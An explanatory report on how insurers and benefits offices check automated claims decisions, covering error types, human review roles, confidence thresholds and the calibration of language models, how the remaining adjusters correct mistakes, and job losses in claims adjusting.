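# Deskilling and the error-correction burden: who checks automated decisions in claims offices

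## How an automated claims decision is made and who can check it

In insurance and public benefits, an automated decision system is software that decides a claim or proposes a decision to staff. Insurers use these systems for claims such as dented cars, burst pipes and medical bills. Benefits agencies use them to work out who receives support and how much. Some systems apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote years ago, such as paying a claim if the policy is in force and the loss is under $500. Others use AI models to estimate a repair bill from a photograph or summarize a medical file.

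Automated claims systems make mistakes, as the clerks before them did. But a clerk who decided a claim had usually also read it, so some checking came with the job. Once software decides, finding and correcting wrong decisions becomes separate work. The error-correction burden is the time, money and stress that the system's mistakes impose on staff and claimants. Another worry is deskilling, a loss of skill that happens when an employer redesigns a job to need less of it, or when people stop practising. Staff who no longer decide ordinary claims may get worse at telling a good decision from a bad one. Who, then, checks the software's decisions, and does the checking get done?

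### The path of a claim

Take an invented but ordinary case. A pipe bursts above a kitchen, and the homeowner claims $7,400 for the ceiling and cabinets.

A homeowner whose pipe has burst reports the loss by chat or phone, and software records the cause, the date and the policy number and files the claim under a category. At the end of 2025, a chatbot took 96% of these first reports without human involvement at Lemonade, an American insurer built around automation. The software might file the burst pipe as a flood, which home policies often exclude. The homeowner is the only person who knows what happened, and she probably cannot see which category the software chose or guess how much it affects her claim.

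Next she uploads photographs and a contractor's invoice, and software extracts an amount, a list of items and a date. Gina Reyes, vice-president of claims at the insurer Openly, wrote in 2026 that tools now transcribe calls as they happen and assess property damage from photos and drone images. If the software misreads a smudged 7 on the invoice as a 1, the claim shrinks to $1,400, and every later step uses that number. An employee could catch this error only by checking the extracted figure against the invoice.

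A rule or a model then compares the facts with the policy. It may settle the claim without any person looking at it, which makes this a straight-through claim. A claim that the system cannot settle, or is set not to settle, is an exception and goes to staff. Lemonade's bot hands over claims that exceed its authority or raise a concern, and it picks the employee by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. That employee opens a screen that shows far more than the homeowner will ever see: instructions for the next steps, fraud alerts, the customer's insurance history and behaviour patterns, and in some cases a finding already made on whether the policy covers the loss.

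The office then pays or refuses the claim and sends a notice. On a straight-through claim, the homeowner is the first person to look at the decision. She knows the loss better than anyone in the office, but she sees only the result and any reason the letter gives. A payment of $1,400 on a $7,400 claim will look wrong to her at once, but she might accept a refusal that cites the flood exclusion if she assumes that the insurer knows its own policy. If the software read the invoice amount as higher than it was, she might never look at the decision again.

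If a claimant complains or appeals, an employee reopens the file. This is the first point at which a person can compare her account with the system's. How far she can correct the underlying data depends on the insurer. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys (2025), summarised a survey of 93 health insurers for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators set common standards. Only 42% said that consumers could challenge or correct the data behind claims decisions, excluding data that federal credit-reporting law already covers.

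The last chance to catch an error is an audit, in which a checker picks finished claims, ideally at random, whether or not anyone complained. The auditor can compare the invoice, the extracted figure, the rule and the letter, and can find overpayments that nobody would report. But the auditor sees only a sample, usually after the insurer has paid. An auditor who checks the decision against the extracted figure without opening the invoice will repeat any misreading by the software. In the survey that Humphreys summarised, 59 health insurers said they audit their AI models and 25 said they do not. Many of the audits they described test a model for bias or for loss of accuracy over time, and do not involve deciding finished claims again.

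### Four kinds of mistake

The homeowner's $1,400 is an example of a wrong denial, meaning the refusal or reduction of a claim that the office should have paid. The claimant bears the cost, so she has a strong reason to object if she can tell that something went wrong.

The office can also err by paying a claim it should have refused, or by paying too much. The insurer or the taxpayer then bears the loss, and the claimant, the only outsider who could report the error, has no motive to do so. Lemonade warns investors that its algorithms might cause it to overpay claims. It lists the harm from denying claims, or from failing to pay them accurately and on time, as a separate risk.

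When a claim is sent to the wrong queue, no money has gone to the wrong place yet, but the claimant waits longer and someone has to send the claim on. Staff notice this mistake easily because they have the claim in front of them and can see that it doesn't belong there. Ahmad Jackson, who worked in claims at a large insurer, told Taylor (2026), in *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*, that misclassified claims arrived in large numbers after his employer gave first reports to an AI system. The reverse error is much harder to notice, because when a claim that needed a person goes through automatically, no employee sees it or can complain about it.

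A false summary states something that the documents do not contain, or leaves out something that they do. A person still makes the decision, but from wrong facts. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster who now advises insurers, told Taylor that one missing point in an AI summary of a medical report can produce an incorrect payout, and that customers tend to blame the adjuster. An office could easily do the same in its own records. If it counts errors by who signed the decision, it will record this one as a human error rather than a software error.

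### Three jobs for a "human in the loop"

Edin Imsirovic, an analyst at the credit-rating agency AM Best, told the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) in August that when he asks insurers how they govern AI, one especially consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and has not seen much documentation. The phrase can also describe three quite different jobs.

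An employee who handles exceptions decides the claims that the system leaves undecided. This work is necessary, but it is hardly a check on the system, because the employee never sees the claims that the system settled alone.

An employee who approves the system's proposed decisions can review and change them before they take effect, which provides a check, at least for claims handled this way. Some laws require a person at this step. In California, only licensed health professionals may issue refusals on grounds of medical necessity, as Cole, Fier and Marzen explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (2026).

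Reconsideration happens after the decision, when a claimant complains or appeals. It can cover any claim, including straight-through ones, but only if the claimant has enough knowledge and energy to start it.

One person may do all of these jobs in a single morning on the same screen, which is probably why they are hard to tell apart. It is harder still when an exception comes with a recommendation, as it sometimes does at Lemonade, because the employee is then handling an exception and approving a proposal at the same time. Still, an insurer that assigns people only to exceptions can truthfully claim to have a human in the loop while nobody looks at its straight-through decisions.

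The NAIC's draft questionnaire for insurers sorts software into three types. Automation involves no human intervention, augmentation suggests an answer to a human who decides, and support supplies information without suggesting an answer. Software whose proposals a person approves is augmentation, while a tool that summarises files would normally count as support. A false summary can influence a decision as much as a bad recommendation can. However, the draft treats models that automate or augment decisions about consumers as having "direct consumer impact", and on a plain reading this would exclude a tool that only summarises.

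### How widely insurers use these systems

The best public figures on insurers' use of AI in the United States come from four surveys that state regulators ran through the NAIC. The NAIC's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the totals for each line of insurance, and Cole and colleagues report the figures for claims separately. Both percentage columns below count insurers that use AI, plan to use it or are exploring it.

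| Line of insurance | Survey year | Insurers responding | AI anywhere in the business | AI in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | no comparable figure |
| Health | 2024–25 | 93 | 92% | 54% |

These numbers need some care. Journalists have already muddled the first row: Wilkins (2026), in *Insurance Companies Already Deploying AI Systems to Deny Claims Faster Than Ever*, gave 88% as the share of car insurers using or planning AI for claims, when it is the share for any purpose. For health insurers two totals are in circulation. The NAIC (2025) announced that 84% currently use AI, while the 92% in Humphreys's memo adds those with plans. (Cole and colleagues put the 84% under the wider heading, which does not fit the memo's count of 86 insurers out of 93.)

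The rows are not quite comparable either, because the life and health surveys counted generalized linear models, a long-established statistical technique, as AI, and the car and home surveys did not. The car figures are also five years old, so they predate the language models that now write claim summaries.

A bigger limitation is that the surveys count companies, so an insurer with one prototype for sorting photographs adds as much to the total as one that settles half its claims by machine. When regulators asked, the companies' use of AI in claims looked fairly modest. Nearly half of the car insurers already used it to give adjusters information, more than used it for any other purpose in claims, and Cole and colleagues conclude that AI in claims more often augments or supports human decisions than replaces them.

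Health insurers favor automating approvals over denials. The survey asked about prior authorization, the insurer's consent to a treatment before the patient receives it. For individual policies, 52 insurers reported AI for approving requests and 9 reported it for denying them, though these counts seem to include planned as well as working systems. Another 29 reported automatic decisions on claims that showed no sign of fraud. If software can only approve, the insurer bears the cost of unnoticed errors because they are wrong payments, but patients bear some of the errors once software can also deny.

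Figures for the share of claims that are automated, rather than the share of companies using automation, have to come from individual insurers. Lemonade reports to investors that it had automated roughly 55% of its claims at the end of 2025, with instant or near-instant processing from start to finish. Lemonade is an unusual company describing itself, and its figure measures the volume of automated claims without showing how many were decided correctly.

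Regulators have also begun to ask insurers about checking. Twelve states were piloting the NAIC's draft questionnaire in 2026. Its questions for insurers with consumer-facing systems cover whether a human is in the loop, how they find and resolve exceptions and errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. The NAIC planned to adopt a final version at its autumn meeting. Regulators will keep individual insurers' answers confidential, so the public may not learn much even if the answers are good.

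### An invented office

No insurer's published figures cover the whole path, so the numbers here are illustrative and describe a made-up office. The office receives 10,000 claims a month. The system decides 8,000 alone, a larger share than Lemonade's, and gets 2% of them (160 claims) wrong. It sends the other 2,000 to staff, each with a proposed decision. Because these claims are harder, 15% of the proposals (300) are wrong.

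Before any review, the system has produced 460 wrong answers, or 4.6% of the month's claims. If the reviewers approve every proposal, all 460 errors remain. If they correct all 300 bad proposals and spoil none of the good ones, 160 errors still remain, because those claims never reach them. Only a complaint or an audit can catch those errors, and only an audit will catch any overpayments among them.

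This arrangement is defensible because reviewers read the files where mistakes are more common. They find a mistake in roughly one of every seven proposals, but would find one in every fifty straight-through claims. To check all 8,000 straight-through claims, the office would have to read four times as many files as it reads now, and it would find about half as many errors.

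## Deciding which claims go to a person

The invented office sends 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly claims to staff because of a rule someone chose. Often the rule is a confidence threshold. The software gives each proposed decision a score between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the decision is right, and the office picks a cut-off. The system settles claims that score above the cut-off on its own and sends the rest to an employee as exceptions. Offices can add cruder rules, such as sending staff every claim over a certain amount.

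If the office raises the cut-off, more claims go to people and it needs more reviewers. Lowering the cut-off reduces the reviewers' work but leaves more of the mistakes for claimants and auditors to find.

### The threshold rule

An office can work out where to put the cut-off from four quantities:

- p, the probability that the system's proposal is right
- c, the cost of having a person review it
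- d, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers correct
- L, the loss from a mistake that nobody corrects

The proposal is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it is wrong, a reviewer corrects it with probability d and saves L. So a review saves (1 − p)dL on average, and it pays for itself when

(1 − p)dL > c.

Rearranged, this means that the system should decide alone when

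p > 1 − c/(dL).

Rules of this kind are much older than language models. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the optimal rule for rejecting doubtful cases to C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition.

Suppose a review costs $4, reviewers catch 60% of wrong proposals, and an uncorrected mistake costs $200. Reviewing a wrong proposal then saves $120 on average, so a review is worth its cost if the chance that the proposal is wrong exceeds 4/120, or 0.033. This puts the threshold for p, the probability that the proposal is correct, at 0.967. A review saves an average of $12 at p = 0.90, which justifies the $4 cost, but only $2.40 at p = 0.98, which doesn't.

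The invented office's split fits these numbers fairly well. A review saves $18 on average among its exceptions, where 15% of the proposals are wrong, but would save only $2.40 among its straight-through claims, where 2% are wrong.

The rule leaves out wrong overrides, in which a reviewer replaces a correct proposal with a wrong decision. If reviewers did this to 1% of correct proposals, and each wrong override cost $200, the threshold would fall from 0.967 to 0.951, because nearly all proposals near the cut-off are correct and reviewers would have many chances to make this mistake. The rule also treats all reviews as equally expensive and equally likely to succeed, and it assumes that nobody corrects an unreviewed mistake, although some claimants complain.

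It also uses a single L, although losses vary widely between claims. The misread invoice for the burst pipe would cost the homeowner $6,000. With that loss in the formula, the system should decide alone only above 0.999. An office that applies one cut-off to every claim will review too many small claims and too few large ones.

### What happens when the office counts less of the loss

The office may bear only part of the $200. Suppose it bears $50, and claimants bear the other $150 in money they never receive and time they spend chasing it. Reviewing a wrong proposal then saves the office $30 on average, and the office's threshold drops to 0.867. At p = 0.90, a review costs $4 and saves $12 if everyone's losses count, but it saves the office only $3, so the office skips it. This can happen without carelessness or dishonesty, because the office's accounts include the reviewer's wages but not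 the claimant's losses.

A lower catch rate has a similar effect. If the full $200 is restored but the catch rate falls to 0.3, perhaps because staff have lost practice at deciding claims, the threshold becomes 0.933. At p = 0.95, a review then saves $3 instead of $6. Fewer claims therefore go to a person when the reviewers are weaker, which is rather perverse. This happens because the formula treats the catch rate as fixed. It covers only whether a review is worth its cost at that rate, not whether to train the reviewers.

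| Situation | Catch rate | Loss the office counts | Average saving per wrong proposal reviewed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | $200 | $120 | 0.967 |
| Claimants bear most of the loss | 0.6 | $50 | $30 | 0.867 |
| Reviewers catch less | 0.3 | $200 | $60 | 0.933 |
| Both | 0.3 | $50 | $15 | 0.733 |

In the invented office, 2,000 reviews cost $8,000 a month. With a catch rate of 0.6, they correct 180 mistakes and prevent $36,000 of losses. If the office bears only $50 per mistake, it saves $9,000, barely covering the cost. If the catch rate also halves, the office saves $4,500 and loses money on the reviews. A manager could then make a sound business case for closing the review desk, even though it still prevents $18,000 of losses a month.

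Insurers don't simply follow this incentive. The NAIC survey showed that health insurers favor automating approvals, even though the incentive should be strongest for wrong denials, because claimants bear the cost. Laws that require a professional to sign denials probably explain part of this, and fear of lawsuits may explain more.

### Cabot Bank: a threshold in practice

In the 1990s, one of the 20 largest American banks tuned its check-processing software in this way. The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied two of the bank's departments in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, where they call it Cabot Bank. From April 1998 they interviewed clerks, supervisors and managers, watched each department work for about ten hours, and obtained the bank's records of productivity and wages.

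Customers deposited 2.8 million checks a day. The downstairs department recorded the amounts and made sure each customer's checks added up to the total on the deposit slip. About 3% of checks needed individual attention and went upstairs to exceptions processing. These included overdrafts, stop-payment orders, checks on closed accounts, suspected frauds, and large checks whose signatures someone had to verify.

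Downstairs, "proof machine operators" had typed in the amount of every check. In 1994 the bank began photographing the checks and installed software to read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of them. When it couldn't read an amount, a fast typist looked at the figures on the image. A typist who was unsure passed the image to a slower colleague, who compared the figures with the amount written in words. These hard-to-read checks stayed downstairs and were not part of the 3%.

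The software sometimes rejected a check as illegible although it had read the amount correctly, and a typist had to key in the amount anyway. It also accepted some amounts that it had misread. These misreadings were particularly costly because they needed "laborious downstream correction" once an employee or a customer had caught them. The bank took both kinds of error into account when it tuned the software to minimise the total cost of processing checks.

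This is effectively the threshold rule, with the typist's time as c and the later repair work as part of L. A stricter setting means more typing but less correction work. The bank accepted some misread checks because preventing them would have cost more. It was also minimising only its own processing cost, which would not normally include the time a customer spends on the phone about a wrong balance.

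Cabot Bank did have one safeguard that many claims offices lack. If the software misread one check in a batch, the total didn't match the deposit slip, and an employee called an image balancer looked for the error. The mismatch exposed the error even when the software was confident in its reading. For the burst pipe claim, adding up the items on the contractor's invoice might expose a misread total in the same way, but no similar comparison would show that the software had wrongly filed the claim as a flood.

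### How Cabot Bank divided the remaining work

The new technology left plenty of work for people, and the managers of the two departments organised it in opposite ways. Downstairs, they followed the equipment vendor's template and split the proof machine operator's job, which had paid $10.03 an hour, into narrow ones. Some employees removed staples and turned the checks the same way up, for $9.51 an hour. Others typed amounts that the software couldn't read, for $10 plus bonuses for speed and accuracy, and the image balancers earned $11. Staffing fell from 67 to 53 people per million checks.

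The jobs upstairs had already been narrow. One group of clerks handled overdrafts, another handled stop-payment orders, and another verified signatures. But a customer who was short of cash might write several checks and then try to stop them, so one check could go to all three groups. Each clerk had to find the same check in a large box and saw only part of the problem. As a result, the bank might wrongly charge the customer both a stop-payment fee and an overdraft fee. If the customer went to a branch to complain, the branch had no single person upstairs to call.

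Managers asked the clerks what would improve the work, and the clerks wanted to divide it by customer account. After 80 hours of training, each clerk handled every kind of exception on a set of accounts. The department had needed 650 people to handle 65,000 exceptions a day. By the end of 1995, before the imaging technology reached the department, it needed 530, a drop that surprised the managers. A year after imaging arrived, it needed 470. Reorganisation accounted for about two thirds of the productivity gain and technology for the rest.

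The bank cut the 180 positions through normal turnover, without layoffs. High-school graduates had held almost all of them. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour in 1998 dollars, so the cost per exception fell by a smaller percentage than headcount. Managers also began recruiting college graduates because they found it hard to teach people to "see the whole picture".

So the cost of a review depends on how managers design the reviewer's job, as well as on the software. Job design may also affect how many errors reviewers catch, since a clerk who sees the whole account is better placed to notice that two fees have the same cause. But Autor and colleagues measured how many exceptions the clerks handled, not how many they got right. Their evidence also comes from one bank's internal figures, and some other banks that adopted imaging kept their exceptions jobs narrow. Still, a claims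 office could easily repeat the old upstairs arrangement by sending the burst-pipe claim to one queue for the flood exclusion, another for the invoice and a third for a fraud alert.

### Can a model supply the probability?

The threshold rule works only if the office knows p. The office can ask a language model to state, as a percentage, how certain it is of each answer. The model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it marks as 90% certain are right.

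Models vary widely in how well their stated confidence tracks whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. The worst, the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. The questions covered topics such as spatial puzzles and the exact wording of novels, so the scores themselves don't carry over to claims.

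Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, ran a test closer to office work, in which models read values from images of charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro gave almost the same average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84.3%. If an office relied on those confidence averages, both models would pass a cut-off of 96.7%, and the office would get about 3 wrong answers per hundred from GPT-5.6-sol and 16 from Gemini-3.1-Pro.

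Overconfidence can be far worse on very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It estimated its chance of success at 62% on average, but succeeded on about 10%. Insurance claims differ from open conjectures, but the result is a reason to distrust high confidence on claims unlike any the office has tested.

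An office can correct for overconfident software if it has claims whose right answers it knows. If claims marked 98% turn out to be right 84% of the time, it can read 98% as 84%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this approach. It found that AI agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking cases by how doubtful they were. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), software had to be 95% accurate on the cases it handled without review. A language model's raw confidence allowed almost no cases through, while a separately built, calibrated score allowed 42%.

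Correcting a model's confidence percentages doesn't necessarily improve the choice of claims for review. A model that marks every claim as 90% certain and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the office can't use those percentages to rank the claims. The office can still sort claims well with a badly calibrated model whose percentages are all too high, as long as they are in the right order. This is why *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treats calibration as neither sufficient nor necessary for choosing which cases a model should answer.

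### How much review a target requires

Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI measured how the quality of sorting affects staff workload. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers used half the cases to choose a cut-off for each system and the other half to test it. They then worked out how many cases a person would have to review for 76% of the final verdicts to be correct.

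GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, with 72.8% and 72.5% of verdicts right on the cases used to choose the cut-offs. But people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had practically no correlation with how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. An office that bought software on accuracy alone could easily end up with a third more review work than it needed.

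Sorting can also fail when a model uses too few confidence values. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five, so the researchers had very few places to put a cut-off, and the only one that worked sent every case to a person. Coarse confidence values also make comparisons at a single target noisy. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3, and its confidence better predicted its errors, but 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable cut-off overshot the target by a wide margin. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is sounder, since Sonnet 5 needed less review and still had the higher estimated reliability.

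A bigger weakness is that no person reviewed any cases; the researchers assumed that review would give the right verdict on 90% of those sent to it. If 60% of those proposals were right to begin with, reviewers would have to correct three quarters of the wrong ones and leave all the right ones unchanged, which is better than the 0.6 catch rate in the invented office. Chatrath and colleagues did calculate that, to meet the target, reviewers had to be right on at least 68% of the cases they received with Sonnet 5 and 81% with GPT-5.4. Here, the weaker confidence signal therefore required both more reviewing and more accurate reviewers.

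The 76% target is also low for an office that decides people's claims. When the researchers raised it to 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of the cases.

### Where the mistakes cluster

Even a well-calibrated score can hide a group of claims that the software keeps getting wrong. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that marks every answer as 80% certain and is right on 80% of them, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. These errors are entirely predictable, but the score can't be used to find them because it is the same for every answer.

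The same could happen among the invented office's 8,000 straight-through claims. Suppose 120 of the 160 errors come from 400 claims with photographed invoices. About 30% of those claims would be wrong, and reviewing all 400 would cost $1,600 and correct 72 mistakes. But if the score were 0.98 for every straight-through claim, none of the 400 would go to a person.

A model can be confident about the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), a model that sorted crash records by severity missed 62% of the most severe class. The researchers set aside the fifth of records on which the model was least confident, 144 out of 718, for people to review. The model did better on the rest, but only 16 of the 144 were in the most severe class, and the share of severe crashes it recognised among the remaining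 records changed only modestly. If a claims office chose cases for review in the same way, a person might check a $60 loss the model was unsure about while a confident mistake on a $6,000 loss went unreviewed.

Recent tests suggest some places to look for clusters of errors, including claims with scattered evidence. Sánchez built an artificial folder of finance and insurance documents and asked six leading models 41 questions about it. With only the relevant files in the folder, the models answered 83% to 89% correctly. With irrelevant files mixed in, this fell to between 68% and 81%. In the cluttered folder, the models still correctly answered nearly all the questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those that needed five. The exact figures depend partly on a grading program whose faults Sánchez documents. It would be sensible to send a person a medical claim that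 depends on a policy, an amendment to it and three letters, whatever the model's confidence.

Models are also weak at interpreting images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged position or direction or miscounted objects, and they repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort added 42 percentage points to its consistency score for mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 3 points for vision.

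An office can't assume that software will correctly read a picture its staff find easy. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on visual questions and worst on those involving calculation and logic, while the models showed the reverse pattern. A manager might mistakenly let the software settle photo claims alone because any employee could count the broken cabinets at a glance. The best models are closing this gap, and GPT-6.2 Astra did nearly as well on vision as on most other tasks. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so their error rates don't represent those for everyday claims.

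On the same test, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. This inconsistency means a homeowner could get a different result by uploading a slightly different photograph of the same ceiling.

An office could run each claim twice and send disagreements to staff, but only about half of the shortfall came from answers that varied between runs. The rest came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and two runs could easily give the same wrong answer to those. Using another company's model for the second run may not help much either, because different models often failed the same version of a question. In one set of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The office would need a fixed rule to send claims that models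 consistently get wrong to a person, and it can write one only after someone has checked enough finished claims to find the pattern.

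## Correcting the system's mistakes: what the remaining staff do

Staff come across many of the software's mistakes without looking for them. A claim turns up in the wrong queue, a summary doesn't match the file, or a customer calls about a payment that covers only a fifth of the damage. Correction work is the time staff spend finding and fixing these mistakes. Much of it falls to adjusters, who investigate losses and decide what the insurer should pay. Some adjusters have described this work to journalists or in anonymous reviews of their employers.

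### What correction work involves

Rerouting misclassified claims, like those Ahmad Jackson described to Taylor for WIRED, is probably the simplest correction. If software filed a burst pipe as a flood, an employee who handles floods would have to read the report, realise that the water came from a pipe, change the cause of loss and pass the claim on. That might take a few minutes. But if the software had already sent a letter citing the flood exclusion, someone would also have to withdraw it, and the homeowner's claim would reach the right queue late.

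Summaries are harder to check. An adjuster can look up a false statement in a summary, but to find the kind of omission that worried Sandy Avina, the former adjuster Taylor interviewed, someone has to read the whole medical report, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Checking every summary thoroughly therefore uses up most of the time saved, and adjusters who skip the checks miss the omissions.

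Frank Palermo, chief operating officer of NewRocket, which advises businesses on adopting AI, wrote in PropertyCasualty360 that claims staff tell him they spend less time collecting information and more time auditing it. *The Adjuster's Year Ahead* (Hashish, 2026) describes a similar shift, in which software takes over intake and summaries while adjusters scrutinise its analysis and defend their own judgments in serious injury cases.

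Correcting a payout can take longer because the wrong figure can end up in several places. Once the software has misread the homeowner's invoice as $1,400, that number may be in the payment record, the letter and the reserve, which is the money an insurer sets aside for a claim. The adjuster has to correct all three and send the homeowner the remaining $6,000. If the insurer paid too much, the adjuster has to ask the customer to return the excess or persuade a manager to write it off.

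Then someone has to talk to the claimant, who may well blame the adjuster, as Avina warned. On a straight-through claim, the adjuster who answers the phone may be seeing the file for the first time.

An anonymous reviewer on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, gave the most specific figure for how long a correction takes. The reviewer, quoted in Claims Journal, wrote that staff often spend 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI-generated mistakes because "supervisors don't verify anything". This is one person's estimate, and it is unclear how frequent "often" is.

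### Why adjusters' reviews are so negative

The review appeared in a study that Glassdoor and the job site Indeed published in August 2026. In that study, 98% of adjusters' comments about AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs. For insurance as a whole, 81% were critical, the third-highest share of any industry.

Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) explains that Glassdoor searched reviews by US employees for AI-related keywords and counted a mention as positive if it appeared under "pros" and critical if it appeared under "cons". If an adjuster found the software useful but wrote under "cons" that the training was poor, that mention would count as critical.

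Another analysis produced much lower figures. The AIDE Institute, which tracks companies' adoption of AI, examined 4,278 reviews that discussed AI, all by employees of S&P 500 companies. It judged 27.5% of them negative at companies whose leaders talked about AI more than they used it, and 7.2% at companies where the reverse was true. The companies and dates differ from Glassdoor's, so the difference in method may explain only part of the gap. Still, the 98% does not measure the share of adjusters who dislike AI.

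Claims Journal and two other trade publications reported the 98% figure without giving the number of reviews behind it, but a small sample probably isn't the main problem. If at least one comment was favorable, there must have been at least 40 comments for the share to round to 98%. If 39 of 40 comments were critical, then allowing for random sampling error, the true share would be between about 87% and 100%, still far above 53%.

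But reviewers choose to write, and the study counts only those who also chose to mention AI, so they aren't a random sample. An adjuster whose software works has little reason to bring it up. This bias applies to every occupation, so it can't by itself explain why adjusters are so much more critical than other workers.

Fear of losing the job is a more plausible explanation. Axios reports that, across all occupations, 25% of the reviews that listed AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs. Even if that share were 90% among adjusters, discarding every critical review that mentioned layoffs would still leave about five critical reviews for each favorable one. Explicit complaints about layoffs are therefore unlikely to account for the whole result, although people who are afraid for their jobs may also judge the software more harshly without mentioning that fear.

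Rank may also affect how employees view AI. In a large collection of workplace reviews, Keum and Wang (2026) found that junior employees write about AI more negatively than senior ones and associate it with personal vulnerability. Bad management may also influence the reviews. In Glassdoor's data, reviewers who criticised AI rated senior managers 1.9 out of 5 on average, while those who praised it rated them 4.0.

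A more basic limitation is that the 98% combines different complaints. One reviewer wrote that AI had replaced thousands of people, another that the company was tracking and forcing its use, and a third doubted the accuracy of some claims work. Only the third complaint and the one about 15 to 20 minutes of repairs concern mistakes. The study is good evidence that adjusters who write about AI are unhappy with it, but it can't show how often the software is wrong.

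Claims Journal (2026) asked a small number of its readers to name the top challenge in claims, and 39% chose workload while 30% chose technology and AI adoption. The two answers are hard to separate, because an adjuster who spends an hour a day correcting the system's mistakes might reasonably call that workload.

### How many adjusting jobs have gone

If insurers are cutting adjusters, fewer people remain to correct the system's mistakes. The Glassdoor and Indeed study reported that employment fell 21% in a year in the claims adjusting industry and 2.5% in the insurance sector as a whole. *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, in Insurance Business, correctly attributes the 21% fall to claims adjusting, but Carrier Management attributed it to the whole sector.

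This industry is much smaller than the occupation. US statistics classify workplaces by their main activity, so the claims adjusting industry consists of firms whose main business is settling claims, usually for insurers that hire them. Adjusters on an insurer's own staff count under insurance carriers. The loss of 13,100 jobs reported in the study implies that adjusting firms started the year with about 62,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* puts the whole occupation at 389,700 jobs in 2025, including the 13% of adjusters, examiners and investigators who work for the federal government. A 21% loss across the occupation would have been about 82,000 jobs, more than the entire insurance sector lost.

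| What the figure covers | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claims adjusting firms | Year to May 2026 | −21% (13,100 jobs) |
| All insurance carriers and related firms | Year to May 2026 | −2.5% (74,800 jobs) |
| Finance and insurance, including banks | Year to August 2026 | −1.2% (82,300 jobs) |
| The occupation, whoever the employer is | Projection, 2025–2035 | −6% (21,800 jobs) |
| Job advertisements for adjusters | Since the post-pandemic peak | −55% |

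The insurance sector has kept shrinking since May. It had 3,007,500 jobs in October 2025, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's *All Employees, Insurance Carriers and Related Activities*. A year later it had 2,917,800, a fall of 3%, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Carriers and Related Activities*.

AI is only one possible reason why adjusting firms lost jobs so much faster than insurers. In October 2025 the consultant Gregg Golson told Claims Journal (2025) that no hurricane had made landfall in the United States that year, and that many losses from the previous few hurricanes had fallen below policyholders' deductibles or come from floods their policies didn't cover. He said insurers were also moving away from full inspections by independent adjusters and having field staff send photographs and measurements to adjusters at desks. When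 an insurer takes work back from an outside firm, the adjusting industry loses jobs even if the insurer hires an adjuster to do it. The Jacobson Group's *September 2026* (2026) reports that claims jobs fell 20.9% in the year to July, while jobs at property and casualty insurers fell 1.7%. That gap fits this account, but it would also fit AI if insurers automated the simple claims they used to send out.

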